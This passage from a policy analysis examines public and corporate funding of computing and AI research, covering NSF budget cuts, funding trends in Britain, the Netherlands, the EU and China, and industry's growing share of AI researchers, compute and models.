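### NSF's defence

NSF told *Nature* that it was investing in fundamental research in line with the administration's priorities and concentrating on longer and larger awards. There is a reasonable case for such awards, since a professor with one large grant writes fewer proposals than one with two small grants, and a longer grant can cover more of a doctorate.

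NSF expects to make 2,100 awards under its FY2027 request, down from 5,800, and the budget cut would account for most of the drop. Larger grants would account for the rest. NSF estimates that the average research grant will last 3.2 years instead of 3.0 and pay $219,000 a year instead of $192,000, making each grant more than a fifth larger in total. On an unchanged budget, grants of that size would reduce the number of awards only to about 4,800.

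NSF's claim to favour AI holds up better in relative terms. Under the FY2027 request, AI's share of the agency's annual budget would rise from 11 to nearly 17 percent, even though the dollar amount for AI would fall. The White House has taken a similar approach across the government. In July 2026 its science adviser told lawmakers that total federal research funding would fall in 2027, while the government pledged $5 billion for AI in science (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*).

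However, not all money labelled AI goes to computing researchers. NSF's AI total includes education, testing facilities and large data sets that researchers in other sciences can use to train models. Some of it will pay biologists and chemists to apply existing AI. That may be a good use of public money, but it does not replace grants for research on algorithms, security or new approaches to AI.

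### Has federal money for computing fallen by a quarter?

Federal obligations for computing research appear to have fallen 24 percent, from $6.66 billion in FY2024 to a preliminary $5.09 billion in FY2025, according to NCSES's *Federal obligations for research, by detailed field of R&D*. Obligations for research in all fields fell 4 percent over the same period. These totals cover all recipients, including companies and government laboratories as well as universities.

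The Air Force accounts for the whole drop in federal obligations for computing research from FY2024 to FY2025. NCSES's *Federal obligations for research, by agency and field of R&D* lists the Air Force's obligations as $1,784 million in FY2024 and a preliminary $50 million in FY2025. Other agencies' obligations together rose by about 3 percent.

The Air Force figure is probably not reliable yet. A year earlier, NCSES's preliminary table for FY2024 listed $293 million for Air Force computing, which the agency later revised to $1,784 million. The DARPA estimate fell from $1,092 million to $936 million.

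| Obligations for computing research, all recipients | FY2024, preliminary | FY2024, revised | FY2025, preliminary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air Force | $293 million | $1,784 million | $50 million |
| DARPA | $1,092 million | $936 million | $1,088 million |
| Department of Energy | $1,578 million | $1,706 million | $1,725 million |
| NSF | $923 million | $915 million | $894 million |
| All others | $1,440 million | $1,322 million | $1,331 million |
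| Total | $5,326 million | $6,664 million | $5,088 million |

Comparing the two preliminary figures is fairer and shows a fall of 4.5 percent, again entirely in the Air Force. Without the Air Force, the two totals are almost identical. DARPA's apparent rise of 16 percent also disappears in this comparison.

Even if the Air Force did cut its computing research that deeply, the direct effect on university labs would be small. By NCSES's count, they received $1.7 million of the Air Force's $1,784 million in computing research funding in FY2024, or about 0.1 percent. NSF's figures are a much better guide to university funding because about 95 percent of its computing money goes to universities. Its preliminary figure for FY2024 was also within 1 percent of the revised one. On that evidence, NSF's obligations for computing research fell by about 2 percent, or $21 million, in FY2025.

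FY2026 is likely to be worse. NSF had a 22 percent shortfall across all fields in mid-September, and if computing had the same shortfall, its obligations would fall by about $200 million.

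## Are other countries cutting too?

Of four other cases with recent figures, only the Netherlands has clearly cut university research funding, and it plans to restore part of the money from 2027. Britain is holding its open grants roughly flat while nearly tripling funding for a national AI programme. China is giving its science foundation more money for grants, and the European Commission has proposed a much larger research programme. None of their budgets has a separate line for computing, so changes in computing funding have to be inferred from related lines.

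### Britain

In August 2024 Britain's new Labour government cancelled an £800 million supercomputer at the University of Edinburgh and a £500 million fund for AI computing, Times Higher Education reported. The Edinburgh machine was to be exascale, able to do a billion billion calculations a second. According to Computer Weekly's *UK government recommits to Edinburgh supercomputer plan with 750m funding pledge* (2025), the science department argued that the previous Conservative government had promised the money without budgeting for it, which Conservatives dispute.

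Ten months later the government changed course. It committed up to £750 million to a national supercomputer in Edinburgh and an extra £1 billion to expand AI computing, according to the UK government's *Scotland to host UK's national supercomputer as Chancellor confirms £750 million investment*. Together, these commitments exceed the funding it had cancelled.

The £750 million is part of the budget of UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the country's largest public funder of research. UKRI's budget was £8,811 million in 2025–26, according to DSIT, the science department. It rises by 4.6 percent in 2026–27 and more slowly after that. The table's figures come from UKRI's *Budget allocations for UK Research and Innovation*.

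| UKRI budget, £ million | 2026–27 | 2029–30 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 9,220 | 9,986 | +8% |
| Curiosity-driven research | 3,653 | 3,638 | 0% |
| of which open grants in engineering and physical sciences | 292 | 295 | +1% |
| AI research programme | 143 | 397 | +178% |
| Connectivity, semiconductors and cybersecurity research | 47 | 54 | +15% |
| Large-scale computing | 240 | 135 | –44% |

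The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), the main public funder of British computing research, awards the open grants in the third row. Computer scientists compete for them with engineers, chemists and mathematicians. If prices rise by 2 percent a year, those grants will buy about 5 percent less in 2029–30 than in 2026–27. In 2028–29 the AI programme will overtake the open grants, with £340 million against their £288 million.

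UKRI funds the AI programme from the part of its budget reserved for government priorities. That part grows by £252 million over the three years, while AI funding grows by £254 million, equivalent to the whole increase. Decreases elsewhere offset increases for some other priorities, such as quantum technology.

Even so, Britain has not simply taken open money to pay for AI. Its largest source of open money is a block grant to English universities, worth £2,258 million in 2026–27. The grant is based on the assessed quality of their research, and they can spend it as they choose. UKRI expects the core of the grant to keep pace with inflation. The total for curiosity-driven research looks flat partly because UKRI will move some of that funding into other parts of the budget from 2027.

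EPSRC's core budget was £640 million in 2025–26, and the only figure published for it in 2026–27 is the £292 million for open grants. Most of the difference probably comes from UKRI's decision to count much of the council's other work under priorities, training and infrastructure, and UKRI warns against comparing the two figures. The campaign group CaSE objected in *Budget allocations for UK Research and Innovation* (2025) that this change prevents anyone from checking the new budgets against previous years. It is therefore unclear whether open grants for engineering and computing rose or fell in 2026.

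### The Netherlands

The Dutch government that took office in 2024 planned to cut €2 billion from education, culture and science. A deal with four opposition parties reduced this to €1.2 billion, according to Times Higher Education's *Reduced budget cuts still ‘disastrous’ for Dutch universities*. One of the main targets was a scheme of starter and incentive grants for academics. Assistant professors with permanent posts could use a starter grant as they wished, for example to hire a doctoral student.

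The 2026 budget cut these grants by €257 million, and two amendments put €65 million back into research, according to the government's answers to the Dutch Senate (Eerste Kamer, *Nota naar aanleiding van het tweede verslag*, 2026). The net cut of €192 million equals about 5 percent of what universities spent on research from their government block grant in 2024. The government acknowledged that the cut left less money for research without a set theme. It argued that no permanent assistant professors had lost their posts as a result, but could not estimate how many other positions were never created.

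In January 2026 three Dutch parties agreed on a new coalition and promised an extra €1.5 billion a year for education and research, NL Times reported in *New coalition* (2026). The 2026 cuts still went ahead because the House of Representatives rejected an attempt to cancel them, according to DUB's *House of Representatives approves budget cuts in education for 2026* (2026). The extra research funding starts at €222 million in 2027 and peaks at €442 million in 2030.

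That will probably not make up for all the losses. The Rathenau Instituut's *TWIN 2024-2030* (2026), a yearly count of Dutch public research money, projected that government spending on research and development (R&D) would fall from €9.6 billion in 2026 to €8.6 billion in 2030. The projection left out the new coalition's plans. The €442 million would cover less than half of the fall, although other ministries, especially defence, may also spend more. The projection for later years also left out the usual yearly adjustments for wages and prices, so the fall in euros should be smaller than projected.

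The government is also restoring the money in a different form, while the starter grants remain abolished. Universities will receive €378 million between 2027 and 2031 to reduce workloads, and can decide how to spend it. A further €132 million a year will eventually go to "sector plans", in which universities agree on which of them specialises in what. The minister has asked them to focus on fundamental research in four areas: digitalisation and AI, security, energy and climate technology, and the life sciences. Each planning committee will gain a member with expertise in these areas, according to the Ministerie van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap's *Brief van de minister van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap* (2026). The ministry has also set aside €185 million to replace the national supercomputer, Snellius.

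The Dutch government is steering research differently from how DARPA did with its go/no-go reviews after 2001. It is narrowing the choice of subject, but it expects universities to spend most of the staff money on permanent contracts, which should allow long projects. Its wider budget leans more towards practical results. Under the plans the Rathenau Instituut analysed, R&D with no direct link to innovation falls by €595 million between 2024 and 2030, while total R&D falls by €351 million, which implies that innovation-related R&D grows by about €244 million.

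### The European Union

European money softens national cuts for Dutch researchers. It averages about €1.1 billion a year and makes up more than 12 percent of their public funding, according to the Rathenau Instituut. Most of it comes through Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, which has a budget of about €95 billion for 2021 to 2027. The European Commission has proposed €175 billion for its successor, for 2028 to 2034, but member states and the European Parliament have to agree on the sum. After inflation, the increase would be smaller than the near-doubling in cash.

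The proposal would also tie the programme closely to a new European Competitiveness Fund, meant to carry results from basic research into companies and industrial policy. The programme would still fund curiosity-driven work as well as research on set themes. The €175 billion covers every field, so it doesn't show how much AI or the rest of computing would receive.

### China

China's closest equivalent to NSF is the National Natural Science Foundation of China (NSFC). Its government appropriation fell by 14.9 percent in 2026, to 51.2 billion yuan, according to its annual budget, *2026年度部门预算* (2026). But the part that pays for its grants rose by 6.1 percent, to 41.9 billion yuan. NSFC attributes the overall fall to lower spending on major science and technology projects, large programmes with goals chosen by the state.

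The budget's itemised lines leave about 14 billion yuan unexplained in 2025 and 3.5 billion in 2026, and the major projects probably account for most of the difference. The budget does not show whether the government ended the projects, finished paying for them or moved them to another agency. It also compares actual spending in 2025 with a plan for 2026, which the government may still add to. On the available figures, NSFC's ordinary grants grew while its state-directed work shrank, the reverse of the British pattern.

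In 2025, NSFC funded 58,800 projects with 37.07 billion yuan ($5.38 billion), according to *NSFC supports nearly 59,000 science projects with over $5 billion in funding* (Li, 2026). Its awards averaged roughly $91,000, and it made about seven times as many as NSF. For 2026, NSFC expected to add about 12,000 grants for young scientists, an increase of more than half, according to *China to boost youth science funding by over 50% in 2026* (Li, 2026).

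Companies have a formal role in choosing some of the subjects NSFC funds. NSFC and companies jointly pay for a fund that supports basic research on urgent industrial needs. One 2026 call lists the oil company CNPC as the partner for a project on making high-pressure plastics. Projects run for four years and receive an average of 2.6 million or 10 million yuan, depending on the type, according to NSFC's *关于发布2026年度国家自然科学基金企业创新发展联合基金项目指南（第二批）的通告* (2026). Together, NSFC's outside partners contribute roughly a tenth as much to its grants as the state does.

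China's total spending on basic research is growing faster than its spending on other research. It rose from 250 billion yuan in 2024 (National Bureau of Statistics, *Communiqué on National Expenditures on Science and Technology in 2024*, 2025) to nearly 280 billion in 2025 (Xinhua, *China hits record R&D spending, unveils innovation push through 2030*, 2026). Basic research still made up about 7 percent of all R&D spending, compared with about 15 percent in the United States.

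### Has China overtaken the United States?

China spent 3.63 trillion yuan on R&D in 2024, or about $506 billion at the exchange rate. An official at its statistics bureau called it the world's second-largest spender, according to Xinhua's *China's R&D spending reports steady growth in 2024* (2025). The US spent more than $900 billion. Chinese spending rose another 8.1 percent in 2025, according to Lu and Liu's *Sci-tech Force Strengthened Amid GDP Growth in 2025* (2026).

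The gap between American and Chinese research spending depends heavily on how the yuan is converted into dollars. Salaries and many other costs are lower in China, so economists often use a rate based on what money buys in each country, about 3.5 yuan to the dollar. At that rate, China spent roughly $1 trillion in 2024, about as much as the United States. This probably overstates China's spending somewhat, because its laboratories pay world prices for advanced chips and imported instruments.

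Total R&D spending in China and the United States is not a good guide to public funding. Companies carried out 77.7 percent of China's R&D in 2024, and the share in the United States is similar. Chinese computer and electronics manufacturers spent 478 billion yuan on R&D, while all the country's universities spent 307 billion. Halving NSF's budget would reduce the US total by only about half a percent.

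The United States still leads China in university research spending. Its universities spent more than $115 billion on research in FY2024. China's spent about $43 billion at the exchange rate, or about $88 billion after adjusting for price differences. These figures cover all fields, and universities in the two countries may count research differently.

### AI and the rest of computing

Britain offers the clearest evidence on whether AI is crowding out other computing research. Its AI research programme is growing quickly, and a smaller budget line for cybersecurity is growing slightly faster than inflation. Research in programming languages, databases and the theory of algorithms depends mainly on EPSRC's open grants, which are losing value. Funding for computing as a whole should therefore rise, while fields without their own government programme slowly lose funding.

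The split may be less sharp in practice because AI programmes can pay for work on chips, software and mathematics, and researchers can rewrite a proposal to emphasise its use for AI. Some of the AI money will go to people outside computing, and UKRI's total includes work it will run for the science department. Another £452 million over four years will support AI in companies.

The Dutch priority, "digitalisation and AI", is broader and could cover most of computer science. But its effect will depend on which subjects the universities choose, and they had not yet chosen when the minister wrote in June 2026. NSF's budget request for FY2027 would go further than either country, raising AI's share of a much smaller total.

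The National Natural Science Foundation of China (NSFC) has a small scheme for research that ordinary review tends to reject. In 2026, its information sciences department asked for important, risky proposals on which experts disagree. The scheme offers 1 million to 10 million yuan for up to five years, increases the funding in stages and may renew it, according to NSFC's *国家自然科学基金委员会信息科学部关于征集2026年度重大非共识项目立项建议的通告* (2026). The call does not give a total budget.

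## Has the balance between government and company funding shifted?

University accounts show little change in the balance. Companies paid for 4.3 percent of computing research at US universities in FY2016 and 4.8 percent in FY2024. The federal share fell over the same period, but mainly because universities spent more of their own money. AI research has shifted much further toward companies, which now build almost all the largest models and hire most people who finish a doctorate in AI. Many professors also have company ties that university accounts record poorly or miss.

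### The federal share since 1980

Federal agencies paid for 70 percent of university computing research in 1980 and 66 percent in FY2024. The 1980 share comes from *Science and Engineering Indicators 2006* (2006), a statistical report by the National Science Board. The FY2024 share is calculated from total spending in NCSES's *Higher education R&D expenditures at institutions in the standard form survey population* and nonfederal spending in its *Nonfederally financed higher education R&D expenditures, by R&D field*.

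| Fiscal year | University spending on computing research | Federal share |
|---|---|---|
| 1980 | – | 70% |
| 1990 | – | 67% |
| 1996 | – | 73% |
| 2000 | – | 67% |
| 2003 | – | 72% |
| 2010 | $1.64 billion | 72% |
| 2013 | $2.07 billion | 75% |
| 2016 | $2.08 billion | 69% |
| 2020 | $2.92 billion | 68% |
| 2024 | $3.96 billion | 66% |

The FY2024 share, 65.7 percent, is the lowest of the 30 years in these tables, but it is only slightly below the shares in 1990 (66.5 percent) and 2000 (66.6 percent), and it recovered both times. The share has fallen nine percentage points since FY2013 but only one since 2000. The FY2013 peak was probably unusual, because universities were still spending some of the stimulus money that Congress approved in 2009.

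Federal funding for computing rose from $1.18 billion in FY2010 to $2.60 billion in FY2024, dipping only in FY2014 and, very slightly, in FY2021. Its share of the total still fell because funding from other sources grew faster, from $463 million to $1.36 billion.

Changes to the survey may account for part of the decline. NCSES replaced an older survey with the HERD survey in FY2010, then found that universities disagreed about what counted as research paid for with their own money. Some reported everything they had set aside for research, while others reported only projects that had won an internal competition. From FY2012, NCSES clarified in the questionnaire that all money designated for research could count, which would tend to raise the universities' share and lower the shares of other funders.

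The federal share of academic computing research funding fell three percentage points in FY2016, a third of its total fall since FY2013. NCSES changed its list of research fields that year, so some of the drop may reflect projects moving between categories. Since then the share has fallen by about half a point a year.

Computing has depended on federal money more steadily than other subjects have. Across all fields, the federal share of university research funding fell from 68 percent in 1980 to 55 percent in FY2024, while the universities' own share rose from 14 to 26 percent. The companies' share was 2.6 percent in 1970, 3.9 percent in 1980 and 5.4 percent in FY2024. Company money has therefore been a small part of American university research for more than half a century, and the universities' own contribution has grown the most. The 1980 figures come from *Higher education R&D expenditures,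 by source of funds and R&D field*.

### Who made up the difference

Three tables break down computing research spending by funding source: the National Science Board's *Higher education R&D expenditures, by source of funds and field* (2018) for FY2016, NCSES's *Higher education R&D expenditures, by source of funds and R&D field* for FY2020, and its counterpart for FY2024.

| Source of money | FY2016 | FY2020 | FY2024 | Growth, FY2016–24 |
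|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal government | $1,443 million (69.4%) | $2,001 million (68.5%) | $2,597 million (65.7%) | 80% |
| Universities' own funds | $400 million (19.2%) | $578 million (19.8%) | $857 million (21.7%) | 114% |
| Companies | $90 million (4.3%) | $156 million (5.3%) | $188 million (4.8%) | 109% |
| Nonprofit organisations | $60 million (2.9%) | $82 million (2.8%) | $110 million (2.8%) | 84% |
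| State and local government | $50 million (2.4%) | $59 million (2.0%) | $96 million (2.4%) | 93% |
| All other sources | $36 million (1.7%) | $46 million (1.6%) | $108 million (2.7%) | 201% |
| Total | $2,078 million | $2,923 million | $3,956 million | 90% |

The federal share of university spending on computing research fell by 3.8 percentage points between FY2016 and FY2024. The share funded by universities themselves rose by 2.4 points and the company share by 0.4. Of every extra dollar that universities spent on computing research over the eight years, about 61 cents came from federal agencies, 24 cents from the universities and 5 cents from companies.

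The timing also doesn't fit well with a corporate takeover of university budgets. Company spending on university computing grew by 73 percent between FY2016 and FY2020, much faster than total spending. Over the next four years, which included the release of ChatGPT and a surge of investment in AI, it grew by 21 percent, little more than prices did, and its share of the total fell. In FY2024 it grew by 2 percent, while federal money grew by 7 percent and the universities' own by 15 percent. Other fields followed the same pattern. Gowder, who analysed the FY2024 survey for the science-policy organisation SSTI, found that after inflation every source of university research money except business grew that year.

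Companies fund less university computing research than the field's commercial importance might suggest. They paid for 4.8 percent of it, which is below the average for all fields, compared with 10 percent in aerospace engineering, 8 percent in chemical engineering and 8 percent in the health sciences (where the survey includes clinical trials). Computing received only 3 percent of the money that companies spent on university research.

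One reason may be that software companies can do research without universities. Drug companies need hospitals and patients for their trials, and many universities run hospitals. A company that wants better algorithms mainly needs people and computers. It can hire the people, and it often owns better computers than universities do.

The mix of federal money changed more than the company share did. Defense and NSF provided nearly equal shares of federal funding for university computing research in FY2016, but Defense was well ahead by FY2024, according to NCSES's *Federally financed higher education R&D expenditures at institutions in the standard form*. Defense funding grew by about 90 percent and NSF funding by about 54 percent. NSF's share of university spending on computing research from all sources fell from 28 to 23 percent. Because defense agencies fund more applied work than NSF does,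 research could shift towards practical goals even while company funding stayed small.

NCSES published the FY2025 survey on 24 November 2026. Universities that announced their results reported growth. At the University of Texas at Austin, federally funded research in all fields rose from nearly $700 million to nearly $850 million, and companies funded $110 million of the $1.37 billion total (UT News, *UT Holds No. 1 Ranking for Research Funded by National Science Foundation*, 2026). Arizona State University's research spending rose by $134 million to $1.137 billion, with engineering accounting for more than half of the increase (ASU News, *ASU research expenditures climb to nearly $1.14 billion*, 2026).

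Universities with good news are more likely to announce it, so these two cases are weak evidence about the average. The survey year also ended in June 2025 at most universities, only a few months after the cuts began. NCSES's *Federal R&D Obligations Increased 4.4% in FY 2024* reports that most agencies expected to commit less money to research in FY2025. However, labs were still spending earlier grants.

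If federal spending on university computing research fell by 10 percent, the loss would be about $260 million a year, and companies would have to spend 2.4 times as much as they did in FY2024 to replace it. The administration's requested cut to CISE is about $587 million a year, more than three times what companies spend in total on university computing research.

### Company support that the survey misses

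The business row in NCSES's *Higher Education Research and Development Survey* (HERD) covers only part of what companies give. The FY2025 questionnaire asks universities to report spending from their operating funds and specifies how to classify each kind of funding.

| Company support | Where it appears in the survey |
|---|---|
| Sponsored research contract | Companies |
| Grant from a company's nonprofit foundation | Nonprofit organisations |
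| Gift that the donor restricts to research | All other sources |
| Gift with no set purpose, which the university spends on research | Universities' own funds |
| Federal money that a company passes on to a university as a subcontract | Federal government |
| New research building | Nowhere |
| Research that a professor does at a company, outside the university's books | Nowhere |
| Cloud credits | Probably nowhere, as the university spends no money |
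| Fellowship for a doctoral student | Depends on whether the university treats it as research money or student aid |

The reporting rules matter most for gifts, which technology companies commonly use to support professors. If a company gives a professor $100,000 for research on computer vision, the university should report it under "all other sources", together with money from foreign governments and other universities. The amount in that category tripled between FY2016 and FY2024. Growth in company gifts could explain the rise, but so could growth in foreign grants, and the published tables do not separate the two.

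An upper limit can still be calculated for the company money that universities record as outside funding. If all the money from nonprofit organisations and in the "other" row had come from companies, company money would have made up 10.3 percent of university computing research funding in FY2024, up from 8.9 percent in FY2016. The true figure must be lower, since the nonprofit row includes independent foundations. Even under this assumption, federal agencies paid more than six times as much as companies did.

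The ceiling leaves out unrestricted gifts, which go into the universities' own funds, and anything that never reaches their books. Nobody collects national figures for cloud credits or the time professors spend at companies. A professor on leave may spend a year at a company doing research with a large computing budget, and none of it will appear in the survey. Professors who consult one day a week or work part-time in a company's laboratory also do work that the university does not pay for or record.

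The way the survey divides fields has less effect. NCSES groups computer engineering, including hardware and software engineering, with electrical engineering. Universities spent another $4.4 billion in that category in FY2024, some of it on computing research by any ordinary definition. Adding the whole category raises the federal share to 70 percent and lowers the company share to 4.5 percent.

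Subcontracts make company influence harder to see. The university correctly reports the money as federal, but the defence contractor that passes it on may set the task and deadline, and the professor may deal mainly with the contractor's managers.

### How many professors have had company money?

Counting the professors who receive company money gives a very different impression from counting dollars. In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla (2021) searched the public CVs and web pages of computer science faculty at four leading universities (Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley) for funding from large technology companies. More than half of the AI professors who disclosed their sources of funding had received some kind of support from such companies.

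The four departments in the study are among the most sought-after partners for companies, so the share is probably lower at an ordinary state university. The study could classify only professors who listed their funding, and professors have a reason to list company awards, which may also raise the share. But they do not have to publish their consulting income, so the search will have missed some ties. The study also counts a small award from years ago the same as a large continuing grant.

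Companies can fund a large share of professors while supplying a small share of research dollars. In a hypothetical department, 50 professors each spend $400,000 a year on research, or $20 million in total. If 30 of them each receive a $60,000 company gift once every three years, 60 percent of the professors have company funding, but the gifts average $600,000 a year, or 3 percent of the department's research spending.

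Abdalla and Abdalla compare this funding with the tobacco industry's support for academics in the twentieth century, which helped the industry cast doubt on the harm from smoking. They argue that technology companies gain a better public image and some influence over which questions academics ask. A count of ties cannot show whether that influence exists, but it does show that a company can have ties to much of an elite department while providing a small part of the department's budget. The dollar share is therefore a poor guide to how many professors might hesitate to displease a donor.

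### Where AI research is done

The clearest shift is in who does AI research. *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* (Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, 2023, *Science*) brings together the main measures, covering the people, computing power and data a laboratory needs and what it produces.

| Measure of industry's role | Early figure | Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson's latest | Newer figure |
|---|---|---|---|
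| New AI doctorates who go to work in industry | 21% (2004) | about 70% (2020) | 71% (2022) |
| Papers at leading AI conferences with at least one company author | 22% (2000) | 38% (2020) | – |
| Largest AI models built by industry | 11% (2010) | 96% (2021) | over 90% of notable models (2025) |

The 2024 edition of Stanford University's annual AI Index report, which used CRA's survey of North American computing departments, found that 71 percent of new AI PhD graduates took jobs in industry in 2022 and 20 percent in academia. In 2011 the shares were about 41 percent each. Most of the shift had happened by 2020, and industry's share has since levelled off.

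The 2025 edition of the AI Index put industry's share of notable new models at nearly 90 percent in 2024, up from 60 percent in 2023, and the 2026 edition put it above 90 percent in 2025. These figures are not directly comparable with those in the *Science* article, because Ahmed and his colleagues counted only the largest models, while the AI Index counts models that its sources consider notable for any of several reasons, such as heavy use or a new record on a test. In 2023, universities could still make the broader list with a small but influential model, though they had already almost disappeared from the list of the largest.

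Companies' share of papers is harder to interpret. A paper counts as industry-affiliated if at least one author works for a company, so a paper by four doctoral students, their professor and one Google researcher counts in full. A paper written entirely on campus with NSF money may also count if the professor lists a part-time company post. Companies' share can therefore rise because they work with universities more, even if university research does not decline.

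The measures can diverge even for a single researcher. For example, a professor may hold a joint appointment at a university and a company. The government pays for most of the research in her university laboratory, and the university's accounts include her federal grant but not her work at the company. The conference, however, counts her papers as industry-affiliated, and if her students take company jobs, they add to the number of new doctorates entering industry.

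The measures also describe shares of a growing field. Universities spent 90 percent more on computing research in FY2024 than in FY2016, before adjusting for inflation, so academic research did not shrink while industry pulled ahead. The 2025 AI Index found that universities were still the main source of highly cited AI research. Counting models favours organisations that can pay for large training runs and leaves out work on theory, testing models, or making them cheaper to run, which universities can do with far less equipment.

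Companies put most of their AI money into their own laboratories, where they control the questions, the publications and the results. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson report that US government agencies outside the Defense Department allocated $1.5 billion to AI in 2021, and that Google spent the same amount on its subsidiary DeepMind in 2019. Google's spending on DeepMind that year was eight times what all companies together spent on computing research at US universities in FY2024.

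### The compute divide

Universities have stopped building the largest AI models mainly because of the cost of computing power. Training a model means repeatedly adjusting its internal settings on large amounts of data, and since about 2012 researchers have found that larger models trained on more data generally perform better. Deep learning, the method that made this possible, also made AI research much more expensive. The gap between those who can afford the necessary machines and those who cannot is called the compute divide.

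In *The De-democratization of AI*, Ahmed and Wahed (2020) studied the early effects of deep learning on who publishes AI research. They collected 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences and treated deep learning's unexpected success in 2012 as a natural experiment. Because it affected AI conferences most, they compared who published there with who would have been expected to, based on trends at other computing conferences.

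Large technology companies and the top 50 universities published more than expected after 2012, while universities ranked between about 200 and 500 in the world published less. Companies increased their presence by publishing more of their own papers and by working with other institutions, mostly elite universities. The study suggests a divide between rich and poor universities as well as between universities and companies.

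Rankings reflect more than access to machines, and elite universities also had more of the few professors who already understood deep learning. The comparison can show that the field became more concentrated after 2012, but it cannot fully separate the cost of computing from the scarcity of expertise, since both would have favoured the same institutions.

In *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*, Besiroglu, Bergerson, Michael and colleagues (2024) found that academic-only teams had become less common in research that needs the most computing, especially on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind today's chatbots. Academics had also turned to studying and adapting models that companies had already trained and released. The authors worry that universities will play a smaller part in scrutinising the most powerful systems, and they recommend public computing facilities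 and arrangements that let outside researchers examine companies' models.

Adapting a company's model is often sensible, because a professor who starts from a free, capable model can study how it reasons or where it fails without paying to train one. But the company has already made the main decisions about the model's design and training data, and often does not publish that data. This makes some questions very hard for outsiders to answer, such as whether the model learned to solve a problem or had seen the solution during training.

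*$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun, Nayak and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 50 academic researchers at 35 institutions about the machines they could use, then measured how long existing models would take to train on such equipment. Two-thirds of the researchers rated their access to computing three or lower out of five, but the measurements showed that a patient academic group could still train some models of moderate size. The paper describes a trade-off between money and time, but a doctoral student who needs 100 days for one training run can try only a few ideas a year, while a company team can try many at once.

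### Professors who leave

Professors have moved to industry along with computing resources and funding. Gofman and Jin (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship*, tracked AI professors who left North American universities for industry jobs between 2004 and 2018 and described the outflow as unprecedented. The 2021 AI Index counted 42 such departures in 2018 and 33 in 2019. Between 2004 and 2019, Carnegie Mellon lost the most professors (16), followed by Georgia Tech (14) and the University of Washington (12).

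These numbers are small beside the total number of computing professors, but each departure removes a teacher and research supervisor. Gofman and Jin found that after professors left, students from the affected universities founded fewer AI companies and raised less money for them. The effect was significant when the professors were tenured, came from top universities or worked on deep learning. They judged local economic conditions unlikely to explain the result and favored the explanation that students learned less about AI.

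In *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (2021), Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues tracked researchers' careers through the affiliations on their papers. They also found a growing net flow from universities to companies, especially from elite universities to firms such as Google, Microsoft and Facebook. Deep learning researchers and more highly cited researchers were more likely to move. The method probably understates the flow because it misses people who stop publishing when they join a company.

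Few people move from industry to academia. According to the 2024 AI Index, the share of new AI faculty in North America who came from industry fell from 13 percent in 2019 to 11 percent in 2021 and 7 percent in 2022, even as universities were hiring more AI professors.

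## Does company money make research more short-term?

Critics of company money claim that companies favour different topics from public funders, want results sooner, and influence researchers they do not pay. Studies of published papers support the claim about topics and give some support to the claim about wider influence, but they barely test whether companies want results sooner. The best evidence on long and short grants is about biologists who had no company money.

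Company funding can change a research topic without shortening the time horizon, which is how long a funder will wait for a result. For example, a company might pay for ten years of work on speech recognition, while a government agency might fund a topic with no market and still demand results in 18 months.

### Which topics companies work on

*A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos, 2020) compared the range of topics in company and other AI research. The researchers collected the AI papers posted by August 2020 on arXiv, a repository where computer scientists share papers before formal publication. Software then sorted the words in the abstracts into more than 550 topics, such as recommendation systems or medical imaging. The researchers counted industry-affiliated papers as company research, so the study measures who did the research, not who paid for it.

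The study uses three measures of diversity. One rises when papers are spread more evenly over topics, and another rises when the topics differ more from each other. The third combines the two. For each pair of topics, it multiplies their shares of the papers by the distance between them, then adds up the results. For two topics at a distance of 1, an even split scores 0.5 × 0.5 × 1, or 0.25, and a 95–5 split scores about 0.05. An even split between two similar topics at a distance of 0.2 also scores 0.05.

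In random samples of 1,000 papers published after 2015, company research was less diverse on every version of all three measures. Company papers focused relatively more on language, vision, search, advertising and hardware for deep learning. Papers without a company author focused more on health care, law and ethics, and on AI methods outside deep learning.

The result is weaker for individual organisations. Klinger and colleagues compared 188 organisations, adjusting for the year and how much each published, since a larger output usually covers more topics. Fifteen of their 18 estimates point to narrower research in companies. The paper marks all 18 as statistically significant, but only five of its reported t-values pass the usual 5 percent test.

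MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon were among the organisations with the narrowest research, alongside Google and Microsoft. These universities also publish the most with companies. Working with companies may have narrowed their research, or companies may look for partners who already specialise in deep learning.

The timing is also inconclusive. AI research as a whole became much more diverse after 2012, as deep learning spread and companies became more involved, then stopped diversifying around 2017. Klinger and colleagues call their analysis descriptive and do not claim that companies caused the change. They also accept that some diversity may be unhelpful, for example if academics stay with older methods because they lack the skills or machines for better ones.

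A narrow field is a problem if today's unfashionable topics turn out to matter later. Backpropagation, the method that trains neural networks, existed for decades before computers and data sets were large enough to make it widely useful. Klinger and colleagues draw on economic models in which competing firms race towards the research that pays soonest and neglect work with larger but later benefits. This would link companies' choice of topics to their time horizon, but it is a theoretical prediction that they do not test with their data.

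### Papers that acknowledge company money

In *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, Gnewuch and Ruas (2025) used papers' acknowledgements to measure funding directly. They analysed about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 1998 and 2022, along with about four million citations to and from those papers. They took the funders' names from Scopus, a database of academic publications. One person checked the most frequent names by hand, and software matched the rest against a list of known companies.

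Industry-funded papers rose from under 2 percent of the total in 2015 to 11 percent in 2020, then fell to 9 percent in 2022. Gnewuch and Ruas suggest that companies have begun to skip conferences and publish on their own websites or as preprints, as OpenAI did with its report on GPT-4. The data stop in the year ChatGPT was released, so they don't cover the investment boom that followed.

| Funding acknowledged | Papers | Median citations | Mean citations | Mean age of the papers they cite |
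|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 4,801 | 86 | 304 | 4.79 years |
| Government or nonprofit | 25,190 | 44 | 171 | 4.92 years |
| None | 19,820 | 10 | 49 | 5.08 years |

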